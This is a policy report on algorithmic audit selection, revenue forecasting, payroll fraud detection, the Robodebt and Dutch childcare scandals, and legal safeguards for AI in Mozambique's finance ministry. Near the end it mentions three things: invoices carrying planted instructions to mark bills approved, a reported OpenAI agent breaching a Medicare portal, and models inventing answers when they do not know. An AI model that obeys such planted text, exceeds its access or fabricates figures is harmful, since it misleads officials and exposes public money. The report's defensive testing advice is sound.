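Until 2018, tax inspectors in Senegal chose all their own audits, using rules of thumb such as avoiding firms with low turnover. In *How to Target Enforcement at Scale*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022) describe working with the tax administration to select about half of the audits in the participating offices by risk score. The 2019 programme covered 1,298 firms in seven tax centres. It included full audits, for which a team visits the firm, and desk audits, which a single inspector does from the office. The paper gives both 10% and 20% as the share of desk audits that went to firms chosen at random.

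The researchers combined tax returns with customs records, state payments to firms and data on sales between companies. They looked for two kinds of warning sign. A discrepancy is a contradiction between a firm's return and another source, as with the carpenter's desks. An anomaly is an unusual figure compared with similar firms, such as a very low profit margin. The final version used four discrepancies and six anomalies. Discrepancies counted for more, because a low margin may only mean the firm had a bad year. The score added up the warning signs from the last four years, with slightly more weight on recent years.

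The score came from a fixed formula. The researchers had also tried machine learning, which predicted past evasion about as accurately but was harder for inspectors to interpret. The administration had few digitised audit results to train a model on.

The formula selected audits less well than the inspectors did, according to *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025). Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits chosen by the formula than those they chose themselves. The formula's audits also detected 47% less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. Even a machine-learning program would have raised the amount of evasion detected only moderately.

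The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The 2022 paper, based on incomplete results, found no significant difference in the amounts detected. A different version by Bachas and colleagues put the gap at 89%. Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026) again give 47% in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*. World Bank staff have checked that the code reproduces the published results.

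Inspectors preferred their own cases partly because they could see which ones came from the "new methods" and partly because they liked large firms. The firms they chose declared 53% more turnover, on average, than those selected by the formula. If the 47% counts an audit that never took place as finding nothing, some of the gap reflects inspectors' reluctance to take on the formula's cases rather than a poor choice of firms. For some desk audits, the researchers gave inspectors a readable summary of the firm's data or its three main warning signs, but early results showed no improvement in what the audits found.

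### Italy's simulation with past audits

In *Refining public policies with machine learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used far more data, with about 19 million returns from Italian sole proprietors and the results of 257,701 audits. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 161,940 audited returns and tested it on another 40,553.

To get around the selective labels problem, the researchers relied on the five years that the Italian tax agency has to audit a return. They took the audits done in the first three years and removed the 10% with the lowest predicted evasion. They replaced these with returns from the same local office that were not audited until the fourth or fifth year, so the true result of every replacement was known. But inspectors had eventually chosen those returns too, so the test gives little evidence about the great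 majority that were never audited.

The swap raised detected evasion by 39%, or about €175 million a year. The removed audits had found only 3.1% of the total, so their replacements must have found

39 + 3.1 = 42.1%

of the original total with a tenth of the audits, or about four times as much per audit as the average. The program gains so much because a few taxpayers hide very large sums.

But large evaders often fail to pay what they owe. When the researchers trained the program to predict recovered money instead, recoveries rose by 29%, or €28 million a year. The reported gains imply that the agency was recovering only about a fifth of the evasion it detected, although this estimate is cautious because it counts late and partial payments as zero. Predicting recovered tax is more useful for a government that needs cash to pay its suppliers.

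Much of the gain did not require advanced software. An ordinary linear regression, which a statistician can run on a laptop, raised detected evasion by 31% and the money recovered by 26%. Replacing the weakest tenth of audits with average ones would have added about 7% to each. The gain in detected evasion also depended on which taxpayers the program could choose, falling from 39% to 18% when each replacement had to come from the same income group as the audit it replaced.

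### Why the two results differ

| | Senegal | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Field experiment | Simulation with completed audits |
| Taxpayers | Firms and professionals | Sole proprietors |
| Basis of the score | Warning signs weighted by judgement | Patterns learned from 161,940 audits |
| Share of audits the program chose | About half | One-tenth |
| Comparison | The formula's audits with the inspectors' audits | The whole audit programme before and after the change |
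| Detected evasion | 47% lower | 39% higher |

The Italian program had an easier task. It only had to find the worst tenth of the inspectors' choices and improve on those, while the formula in Senegal was compared with the inspectors' best cases. The Italian simulation also assumed that inspectors would carry out every audit with their usual care, so it could not have revealed the problem found in Senegal, where they did not.

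Whether a formula selects audits better than inspectors do also depends on what the inspectors know and what data is available for the formula. An inspector in Dakar who specialises in one trade may know which importer has just built a second warehouse. The researchers had outside data for only about 28% of taxpayers. In their early results, the formula was more likely than the inspectors to uncover evasion at firms with outside data and less likely at firms without it. Inspectors in an Italian office with thousands of small returns can't know each taxpayer so well, but their database holds a lot of detail on all of them.

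Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) found in *Discretion versus algorithms* that algorithms in Senegal valued property for tax better than officials did, mainly because the officials knew too little. This task suits algorithms because anyone can record a house's size and location, whereas a company's hidden sales are missing from its tax return. Algorithms may also work well in customs. The International Growth Centre reports that a risk program in Paraguay raised the share of inspected shipments with fraud from 18% to 73%, while full inspections fell by about 70%.

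Mozambique's position is closer to Senegal's, since it probably has few digitised audit results. The new duty to submit invoices could help most, because it would provide outside data on many more firms. The tax authority could start by letting a program replace only the least promising tenth of the inspectors' list, as in the Italian simulation. It should also require inspectors to give a written reason when they drop one of the program's cases, so that it can distinguish bad predictions from audits that nobody wanted to do.

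### Projecting the year's revenue from its first half

Tax audits bring in money slowly. To pay its bills on time this year, the treasury needs to know how much revenue will arrive and when. By the end of June 2026 the state had collected 183.3 billion meticais, according to a budget report seen by Lusa. This was 45.03% of the annual forecast, which must therefore be

183.3 ÷ 0.4503 = 407 billion meticais.

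Doubling the first half's revenue gives 366.6 billion, about 40 billion short, but this assumes that revenue arrives evenly through the year, which it seldom does. Companies pay some taxes on fixed dates, and shops sell more before Christmas. A forecaster would ask what share of the year's revenue the state usually collects by June.

| Usual share collected by June | Projected revenue for 2026 (billion meticais) | Shortfall (billion meticais) |
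|---|---|---|
| 45% | 407 | None |
| 47% | 390 | 17 |
| 50% | 367 | 40 |

A difference of five percentage points in the seasonal pattern determines whether the state is on target or has a serious problem. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was 6.7% higher than the 171.8 billion meticais collected in the same period of 2025. If the second half grows at the same rate, the state will reach 407 billion only if it collected about 381.5 billion in the whole of 2025, which the finance ministry can easily check.

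One year is a weak guide, and 2025 is a particularly poor one because it began during five months of violence after the elections. If the unrest held back tax payments early in the year, the first half's share of the annual total was unusually small, and a 2026 projection based on that share would be too high.

A statistical program can improve revenue forecasts by learning the monthly pattern of each tax over many years and adjusting for prices and imports. The tax authority could also see a fall in sales several weeks sooner if it received invoices promptly. According to PLMJ, a company's return for value added tax is due by the end of the following month, so the treasury learns of weak sales in March at the end of April. The ministry should still compare any AI forecast with a simple spreadsheet that adds growth to last year's monthly figures. It does not need the program unless the program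 is more accurate than the spreadsheet in years it was not trained on.

Official forecasts can also be too high because a higher number allows a bigger budget. In June 2025 the fiscal framework put 2026 revenue at 417.4 billion meticais. The budget parliament approved that December put it at 407 billion, allAfrica reported. If the ministry published the program's forecast beside the official one, a minister who preferred the higher figure would have to explain why.

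### Floods and other shocks

360 Mozambique attributes July's cut in the growth forecast, from 2.8% to 0.59%, to climate events and major political and economic developments. The government estimated that recovering from the floods would cost 102 billion meticais, a quarter of the revenue it expected for the year.

No program trained on past revenue would have predicted in 2025 that those floods were coming, because tax records contain nothing about the next season's rain. With enough past disasters in its data, a program could estimate how much revenue a flood usually costs and how often to expect one.

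Human experts had to revise their forecasts too. In March, Banco de Moçambique's *Economic Outlook and Inflation Forecasts Report* (2026) predicted moderate growth but warned that the conflict in the Middle East had made the outlook much more uncertain. Two months later, its *Relatório de Conjuntura Económica e Perspectivas de Inflação* (2026) predicted weak growth.

Software is more useful once a shock has happened, because it can recalculate every tax the next day. A rough version of the sum is easy. If revenue moves in line with the size of the economy, the lower growth forecast cuts it by

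407 × (1 − 1.0059 ÷ 1.028) ≈ 9 billion meticais.

That is less than a quarter of the 40 billion gap estimated by doubling. The rest would have to come from the seasonal pattern, an optimistic budget or damage to taxpayers that the growth figure does not capture. Nobody can know in July which of these is the cause, so the treasury should plan for a range, for example 367 to 407 billion, and hold back some spending until the range narrows.

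### Turning the forecast into spending limits

When revenue falls, the money left to pay suppliers falls by a much larger percentage. First-half revenue averaged 30.6 billion meticais a month. Wages and debt service take 86% of that, or about 26.3 billion, which leaves 4.3 billion for everything else, including suppliers. If revenue fell by 10% and those two items stayed the same, the remainder would drop by 71% to 1.2 billion, unless the state borrowed more.

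Mozambique spent 188.3 billion meticais in the first half of 2026, or 36.16% of its annual limit, so offices could still spend about 332 billion. If they spend all of it and revenue only matches the first half's, the state would need 149 billion from other sources. The budget planned to cover a deficit of 113.7 billion with grants and loans, and the state used about 5 billion of that in the first half. Even if all the remaining grants and loans arrive, about 40 billion meticais of bills would go unpaid, equal to half the existing debt to suppliers.

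The state will probably spend less than that. First-half spending was 11.8% lower than a year earlier, which the government calls relatively prudent in its report. But some of the drop may be due to unpaid invoices, as with the 2025 deficit.

A better forecast prevents arrears only if the ministry lowers the limits on new contracts soon enough. Suppose a hospital may commit 100 million meticais this year and has signed contracts for 40 million by July, when the treasury learns that it will have only 90 million for the hospital. If the ministry immediately cuts the hospital's remaining limit from 60 to 50 million, and e-SISTAFE rejects anything above that, the hospital ends the year without new arrears. If the ministry waits until October, the hospital may already have signed contracts for 95 million, leaving 5 million in bills that the treasury can't pay.

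Early cuts also do harm when the forecast is too low, because the hospital postpones a repair it could have afforded. The ministry should therefore release the money again when revenue recovers. It also has little room to cut new projects. Lusa (2026) reports that the fiscal framework for 2027–29 leaves 15.2 billion meticais of domestic money for priority investment in 2027, after fixed spending and other commitments. A shortfall of 40 billion would be more than two and a half times that amount, so even if the ministry cancelled all of those projects, it would have to borrow more or cut spending it now treats as fixed.

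## Testing the tools and protecting people from their errors

Any tool that checks salaries, invoices or tax returns will make mistakes, and the finance ministry can count most of them by testing the tool before it affects anyone's money. It is unknown whether the strategy or the digital plan requires such tests. The draft national AI strategy, which covers public administration among other fields, does include regulatory sandboxes. News Central's *Mozambique Moves to Govern AI* describes these as controlled settings where developers and regulators try out a system before wider use.

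### From old records to live payments

A program that looks for irregular salaries should first be tested on past payrolls. Auditors collect payroll months in which they know which salaries were proper, and withhold the answers from the people who built the program. The test months should be later than the ones the builders used, because the ministry will use the program on future payrolls. The program's results should also be compared with those of a simple query for duplicate tax numbers. If the query finds as many irregular salaries, the ministry can use it instead and save the difference in cost.

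Testing a program on past cases makes it look better than it is, because they include only the frauds that somebody found. A trial on live data is a harder test. For about six months, the program flags suspicious records, but payroll officers do not see the flags and pay everyone as usual. Inspectors then check a random sample of the flagged records. The trial should include the start of the school year, when many teachers change posts and legitimate records look unusual.

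The next step is a pilot in one ministry, where officials receive the flags and act on them. This tests how staff respond to the flags as well as how the software performs. In Senegal, inspectors were less willing to carry out audits that a formula had chosen, which no test on old data could have revealed. A medium-sized ministry with fairly complete records would suit the pilot. The finance ministry should also track a similar ministry without the tool over the same months, or it will credit the software with savings that came from the proof-of-life checks.

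The limits below are suggestions. The ministry should choose its limits and write them down before the first results arrive, because afterwards everyone with a stake in the project will have a reason to call the results good enough.

| Step | Go on if | Repair and repeat if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | The program finds at least a quarter more irregular salaries than the query, with the same number of flags | It works in Maputo but not in some provinces | It does no better than the query |
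| Trial run without effect | At least half of the flags left after a second check are real, and staff could clear each month's list within the month | Most false flags have one cause, such as wrong dates of birth | Two repairs bring no improvement |
| Pilot in one ministry | Savings exceed the cost of the checks | Officials leave many flags unopened | Honest employees lose pay because officials confirm flags without looking into them |
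| Extension, one ministry at a time | Each new ministry passes a short trial run of its own | Appeals rise or the share of real cases falls | The checks cost more than they save for a full year |

The ministry can only stop if it can afford to, so any contract to buy the tool should let it leave after each step without paying for the next one.

### How a good tool produces mostly false flags

Suppose the state has 400,000 payroll records and 1% of them are irregular. A tool catches 90% of the irregular records and wrongly flags 5% of the proper ones. (All of these figures are illustrative.) There are 4,000 irregular records and 396,000 proper ones, so the tool produces

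4,000 × 0.90 = 3,600 true flags and 396,000 × 0.05 = 19,800 false flags.

Its precision, the share of flags that are real problems, is

3,600 ÷ (3,600 + 19,800) = 15.4%.

A vendor could truthfully advertise this tool as 95% accurate, because it classifies about 380,000 of the 400,000 records correctly. But a tool that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate. The ministry should therefore ask for the number of false flags rather than the accuracy.

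If the payroll system stopped every flagged salary, 5.5 honest employees would lose their pay for each irregular case. At an average salary of 15,000 meticais, also an invented figure, the state would withhold 297 million meticais a month that it owes, along with 54 million that it should not be paying. Many of the 19,800 honest employees affected would be teachers and nurses with rent due, and some would have to travel to a provincial capital to prove that they exist.

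The same list is still useful for choosing which files to check. Suppose a clerk's check of one file costs 300 meticais. Finding one irregular salary then costs 300 ÷ 0.154, or about 1,950 meticais, much less than one month of that salary. A precision of 15% can be enough to justify checking a file but not stopping a salary, so the precision a tool needs depends on what officials do with its flags.

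A second check that uses different evidence changes the result a great deal. Suppose the ministry compares the flagged records with recent attendance reports, and this check also confirms 90% of irregular cases and wrongly confirms 5% of proper ones.

| | True flags | False flags | Precision | Irregular records missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 3,600 | 19,800 | 15% | 400 |
| Second check with separate evidence | 3,240 | 990 | 77% | 760 |
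| Second check that repeats half of the first one's errors | 3,240 | 10,395 | 24% | 760 |

The last row shows the result if half of the false flags come from wrong dates of birth in the staff register and the second check uses the same register. Because it relies on the same wrong dates, the second check confirms all 9,900 of those false flags, along with 5% of the other 9,900.

Even after a good second check, 990 honest people remain on the list, so someone still has to call or visit the school before the treasury stops any pay. The work takes time but is manageable. A clerk who reviews 20 files a day would need 1,170 working days for the original 23,400 flags, or about a year's work for five people.

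Precision also falls as the ministry removes irregular records from the payroll. If it removes three-quarters of them, the same tool will produce 900 true flags and 19,800 false ones the following year, a precision of 4%. The list would then be hardly worth the clerks' time, and a ministry that had measured precision only during the pilot would not know why its staff had stopped reading it.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

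From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to look for people who had been overpaid social security. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. The system spread each total evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported. The government demanded repayment from people who could not explain the difference (Beach 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*).

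An invented case shows the flaw. A waiter earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses the job and lives on benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income. Averaging gives

26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000

for every fortnight of the year, so it looks as if the waiter hid A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. Both databases are correct and the debt is false.

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, about A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly from their tax refunds and bank accounts. Checks went back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so some people needed payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. Others could not answer the letters because of disability or distress. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report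 unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that file notes meant to protect vulnerable people often lapsed.

The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, points out that Robodebt was not technically an AI system. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, blames the failure on people's poor judgement about the limits of the machine. The program carried out the calculation its designers had asked for, but the method was wrong for anyone with irregular work. Testing it on a few hundred past cases with known payslips would probably have exposed the error before the first letter went out.

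The legal fault was separate. The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated from averaging alone. It had also left people to show that they did not owe the money, without first establishing that they did.

Management did the most to prolong the damage. Tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, and the government had legal advice that the method was unlawful. Beach finds that the lack of a legal basis was clear by 2017 at the latest, yet the scheme ran for another two and a half years. The Federal Court of Australia's summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) attributed this to incompetence, citing little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. Royal commissioner Catherine Holmes, who later had more documents and witnesses, found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's weak legal foundation,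 AAP reported.

The scheme also failed financially. The government had planned to save about A$1.5 billion, according to Field's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. Bill Shorten, a minister when the commission reported in 2023, cited its estimate that the scheme had cost A$971 million. In June 2026 the court approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. The total cost to the government is more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

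### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

By the usual early estimate, the Dutch tax administration wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and it demanded tens of thousands of euros from many of them. The self-learning program it used from 2013 to score applications for risk was itself discriminatory, because one of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the administration €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawfully using nationality data.

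Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that they received no information about why a score was high. An official who sees only that a family is "high risk" has little to check and some reason to assume guilt. Human review protects people only if the reviewer knows the reason for the flag and has time to reject it.

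The administration's reading of the law did more harm than the score. Parents who could not document a small part of their own childcare costs had to repay the whole allowance. A mother who had received €10,000 could owe all of it if she lacked proof of a €300 payment. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019, so even a perfectly fair program would have exposed parents to ruinous penalties. Management also failed, and most victims waited years for redress after the national ombudsman criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families in 2017.

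The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. Shorten (2021), then in opposition, complained that no Australian minister had lost their job over Robodebt.

In both countries, people lost money because they could not produce a document. This risk would arise more often in Mozambique, because many of the missing documents would be the state's own. A rule that treats a missing document as evidence against the employee would punish people whose appointments the audit court has been slow to approve.

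### When a language model does not know the answer

Large language models can also make up facts that are in no database, an error that neither scandal involved. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. It reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

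These rates are shares of the questions a model could not answer correctly, so a model that answers nearly every question correctly and guesses at the rest can have a high rate and still make few mistakes. The test also asks about general knowledge, whereas a model that reads invoices is given the document and should do better. If the rates did carry over, and 50 of 1,000 scanned contracts had no legible delivery date, the model would invent about 30 dates at a rate of 59% and two at 4%. In either case, a finance officer looking only at the column of dates could not tell which ones were invented.

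The ministry should test models on its own paperwork, including documents with missing pages, coffee stains and contradictory totals. Where these problems leave a figure unclear, the model should leave the field blank. The ministry can also require the model to give the page and line for each figure, so that an ordinary program can check whether the figure is there. A supplier could try to manipulate the model by adding an instruction to an invoice to treat the bill as approved, so testers should try this before the model is used on real invoices.

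A model at the finance ministry should be able to open only the records its task requires, even if it gives good answers. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026 and that the government learned of it only in September.

To read invoices, the model needs only a copy of the day's documents and a form to fill in. It does not need a password for e-SISTAFE, access to the payroll or a connection to the open internet. It should never be able to change a supplier's bank account number, because one altered digit can send a genuine payment to a thief. If the ministry later lets a model prepare payments, an official should release them from a separate account that the model cannot use.

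### The rules in force and those still pending

Mozambique has new computer security laws but does not yet have a general data protection law or an approved AI strategy.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | What it means for an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law (13/2026) | In force since 29 September; detailed regulations still due | Security requirements, an internal auditor, reports of serious incidents |
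| Cybercrime Law (14/2026) | In force since 29 September | Prison for unlawful changes to data and for computer fraud |
| Electronic Transactions Law (3/2017) | In force, but many organisations do not fully comply | A data protection officer |
| Personal data protection bill | Still a proposal | Rights to information, objection and correction |
| National AI strategy | In preparation, for 2027–2031 | Supervised testing, if the final text keeps it |

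Parliament adopted the first two laws on 16 April 2026 (Quenum, 2026, *Mozambique Tightens Cyber Regulations With New Legal Measures*). PLMJ's *New legal framework for cybersecurity and cybercrime* explains that the cybersecurity law covers public administration. Each public body must appoint a cybersecurity officer and an internal cybersecurity auditor, and set up a team to respond to attacks. The cabinet has until 28 December, 180 days after publication, to issue the regulations. Until the authority sets a deadline for reporting incidents, a ministry could report a breach months after it happened and still meet its duty to report.

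A secure system can still treat people unfairly. Robodebt did so without being hacked, and it would have passed a cybersecurity audit if its passwords and servers were in order. The data protection bill addresses this problem more directly. According to PLMJ's November 2025 summary, public bodies would have to tell people why and how their data is processed and how to exercise their rights. People could ask for corrections and, in certain situations, object. The bill treats a person's economic situation as sensitive data, which would presumably include much of the payroll and tax records. The summary does not mention a right to have a person review an automated decision, so parliament should add one if the bill lacks it.

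In August 2026 the authorities were preparing to send the bill to parliament, Lusa reported. The finance ministry already has duties under the Electronic Transactions Law (Law 3/2017), which requires organisations that process personal data to appoint a data protection officer. The first inspections by INTIC, the state's information technology regulator, found that many organisations had not fully met the law's requirements. INTIC's president, Lourino Chemane, said it would start to enforce them.

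INTIC also leads the work on the AI strategy, with support from UNESCO, according to CADE's *Mozambique begins work on national AI strategy with UNESCO support*. EU SEE's *Public Consultation on the First Draft of Mozambique’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) urged civil society groups to raise concerns about privacy and digital rights during the consultation, which ended on 4 June 2026. On 3 December a senior official at the communications ministry said the government was preparing the strategy for 2027–2031, allAfrica reported. The digital plan began in 2026, so the finance ministry could buy its first tools before the national strategy exists, but it can write the four testing steps into its own contracts now. Some sectors may get their own rules first. Cabinet was due to receive AI rules for education before the end of the year, according to Whitehead's *Mozambique Drafts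 AI Rules for Schools and Universities* (2026).

### Who could audit an AI tool

The General Inspectorate of Finance is the natural first auditor, because it already checks how ministries spend money and could compare the program's flags with what inspectors find. The audit court could then examine whether the ministry acted on the results. Both need the version of the program in use on a given day, the data it had, and a log of each flag with the name of the official who closed it, but they don't need to understand every line of code.

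Missed cases are much harder to find than false flags, because somebody complains about a false flag. In the payroll example, 400 irregular records remain among the 376,600 that the tool did not flag, so a random sample of 1,000 would turn up about one. An easier method is for auditors to add 50 invented employees to a test copy of the payroll and count how many the tool catches. This only tests for tricks the auditors can think of, so they should design some of the test cases with payroll clerks, who know where the gaps are.

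INTIC could audit security and data protection, but it also promotes the AI strategy, carries out the functions of the cybersecurity authority and would probably become the data protection authority. It also runs the secretariat of the National Commission for Artificial Intelligence, which the cabinet created by decree in April 2026. The commission is an advisory body under the minister responsible for information technology, according to JLA Advogados' *Creation of the National Commission for Artificial Intelligence in Mozambique* (2026). It can assess ethical and legal questions, but its listed powers do not include ordering a ministry to switch off a tool. It must publish reports twice a year, which would be a good place for the error rates of government tools.

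Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government agreed to consider one. For Mozambique, a separate agency would be a poor use of scarce specialists while the audit court cannot complete its planned audits. Two or three data analysts at the court would cost less and report to an institution outside the ministry that runs the tools.

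The security services could escape much of this scrutiny. The cybersecurity law excludes bodies whose systems serve defence or internal security, and authorities could waive the data protection rules for similar reasons. Those bodies include the police and the armed forces, where payroll checks might well find the most problems. The audit court should at least be able to see the number of flags and how officials resolved them, even if the names stay secret.

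### How to contest a decision

Mozambican administrative law already lets people complain to the office that made a decision, appeal to a higher official and go to court. These routes are of little use to someone who does not know that a program was involved or what it found. A teacher who receives a letter saying only that "the system has identified an irregularity" has nothing specific to dispute, but if the letter explains that the same tax number appears on the payrolls of a school in Gurué and a hospital in Quelimane, she can reply that she has never worked at the hospital.

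The Royal Commission recommended a clear path to review, a plain explanation of how each automated process works, and no recovery of a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows it. Mozambique could adapt these rules to its payroll, payments and taxes as follows.

| Person | What the notice should contain | What happens during the dispute | Who reviews the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
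| Employee | The records that conflict and the month concerned | The salary continues | The ministry's human resources office, then the General Inspectorate of Finance |
| Supplier | The invoice, the amount in doubt and the missing proof | The treasury pays the undisputed part | A finance officer who did not approve the purchase, then the treasury |
| Taxpayer | The transactions that the inspector questions | The risk score creates no tax debt | A second inspector, then the courts |

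This costs the state money when a false employee disputes every notice, because it goes on paying them for another month or two. The ministry can limit the loss by setting a short deadline for its own decision, for example 30 days, and by reclaiming the money if the fraud is proved. Back pay will not undo the harm to an honest nurse who misses two salaries and has to borrow at a high rate or leave her post.

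Publishing every rule would also help cheats. If the ministry announced that it flags purchases only when three fall within 30 days, some officials would buy on day 1, day 16 and day 31. The ministry can publish the kinds of checks and the data they use, and give the exact limits only to auditors and independent experts. A person who is flagged should still learn the facts behind the flag, since nobody can correct a wrong date of birth without knowing that it caused the flag.

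Employees and small suppliers far from Maputo also need a way to object without the internet. A district office could take a spoken complaint, write it down and give the person a dated receipt. At the conference on 3 December, Finland's ambassador called for using radio to reach communities with poor internet access. A short broadcast before a payroll check would be a cheap way to tell people what the letters look like and where to go.

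Individual appeals do not fix a bad rule by themselves. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that Australia's reforms give individuals better protection but do little about the deeper causes of such schemes. During Robodebt, people won their cases at the tribunal while the government kept sending the same letters to everyone else. The commission therefore recommended that officials refer tribunal rulings with wider significance to senior staff, and that the tribunal publish them. In Mozambique, if 30 teachers in one district win appeals over the same wrong date, CEDSIF should suspend that check nationwide, correct the register and write to the teachers who never appealed.
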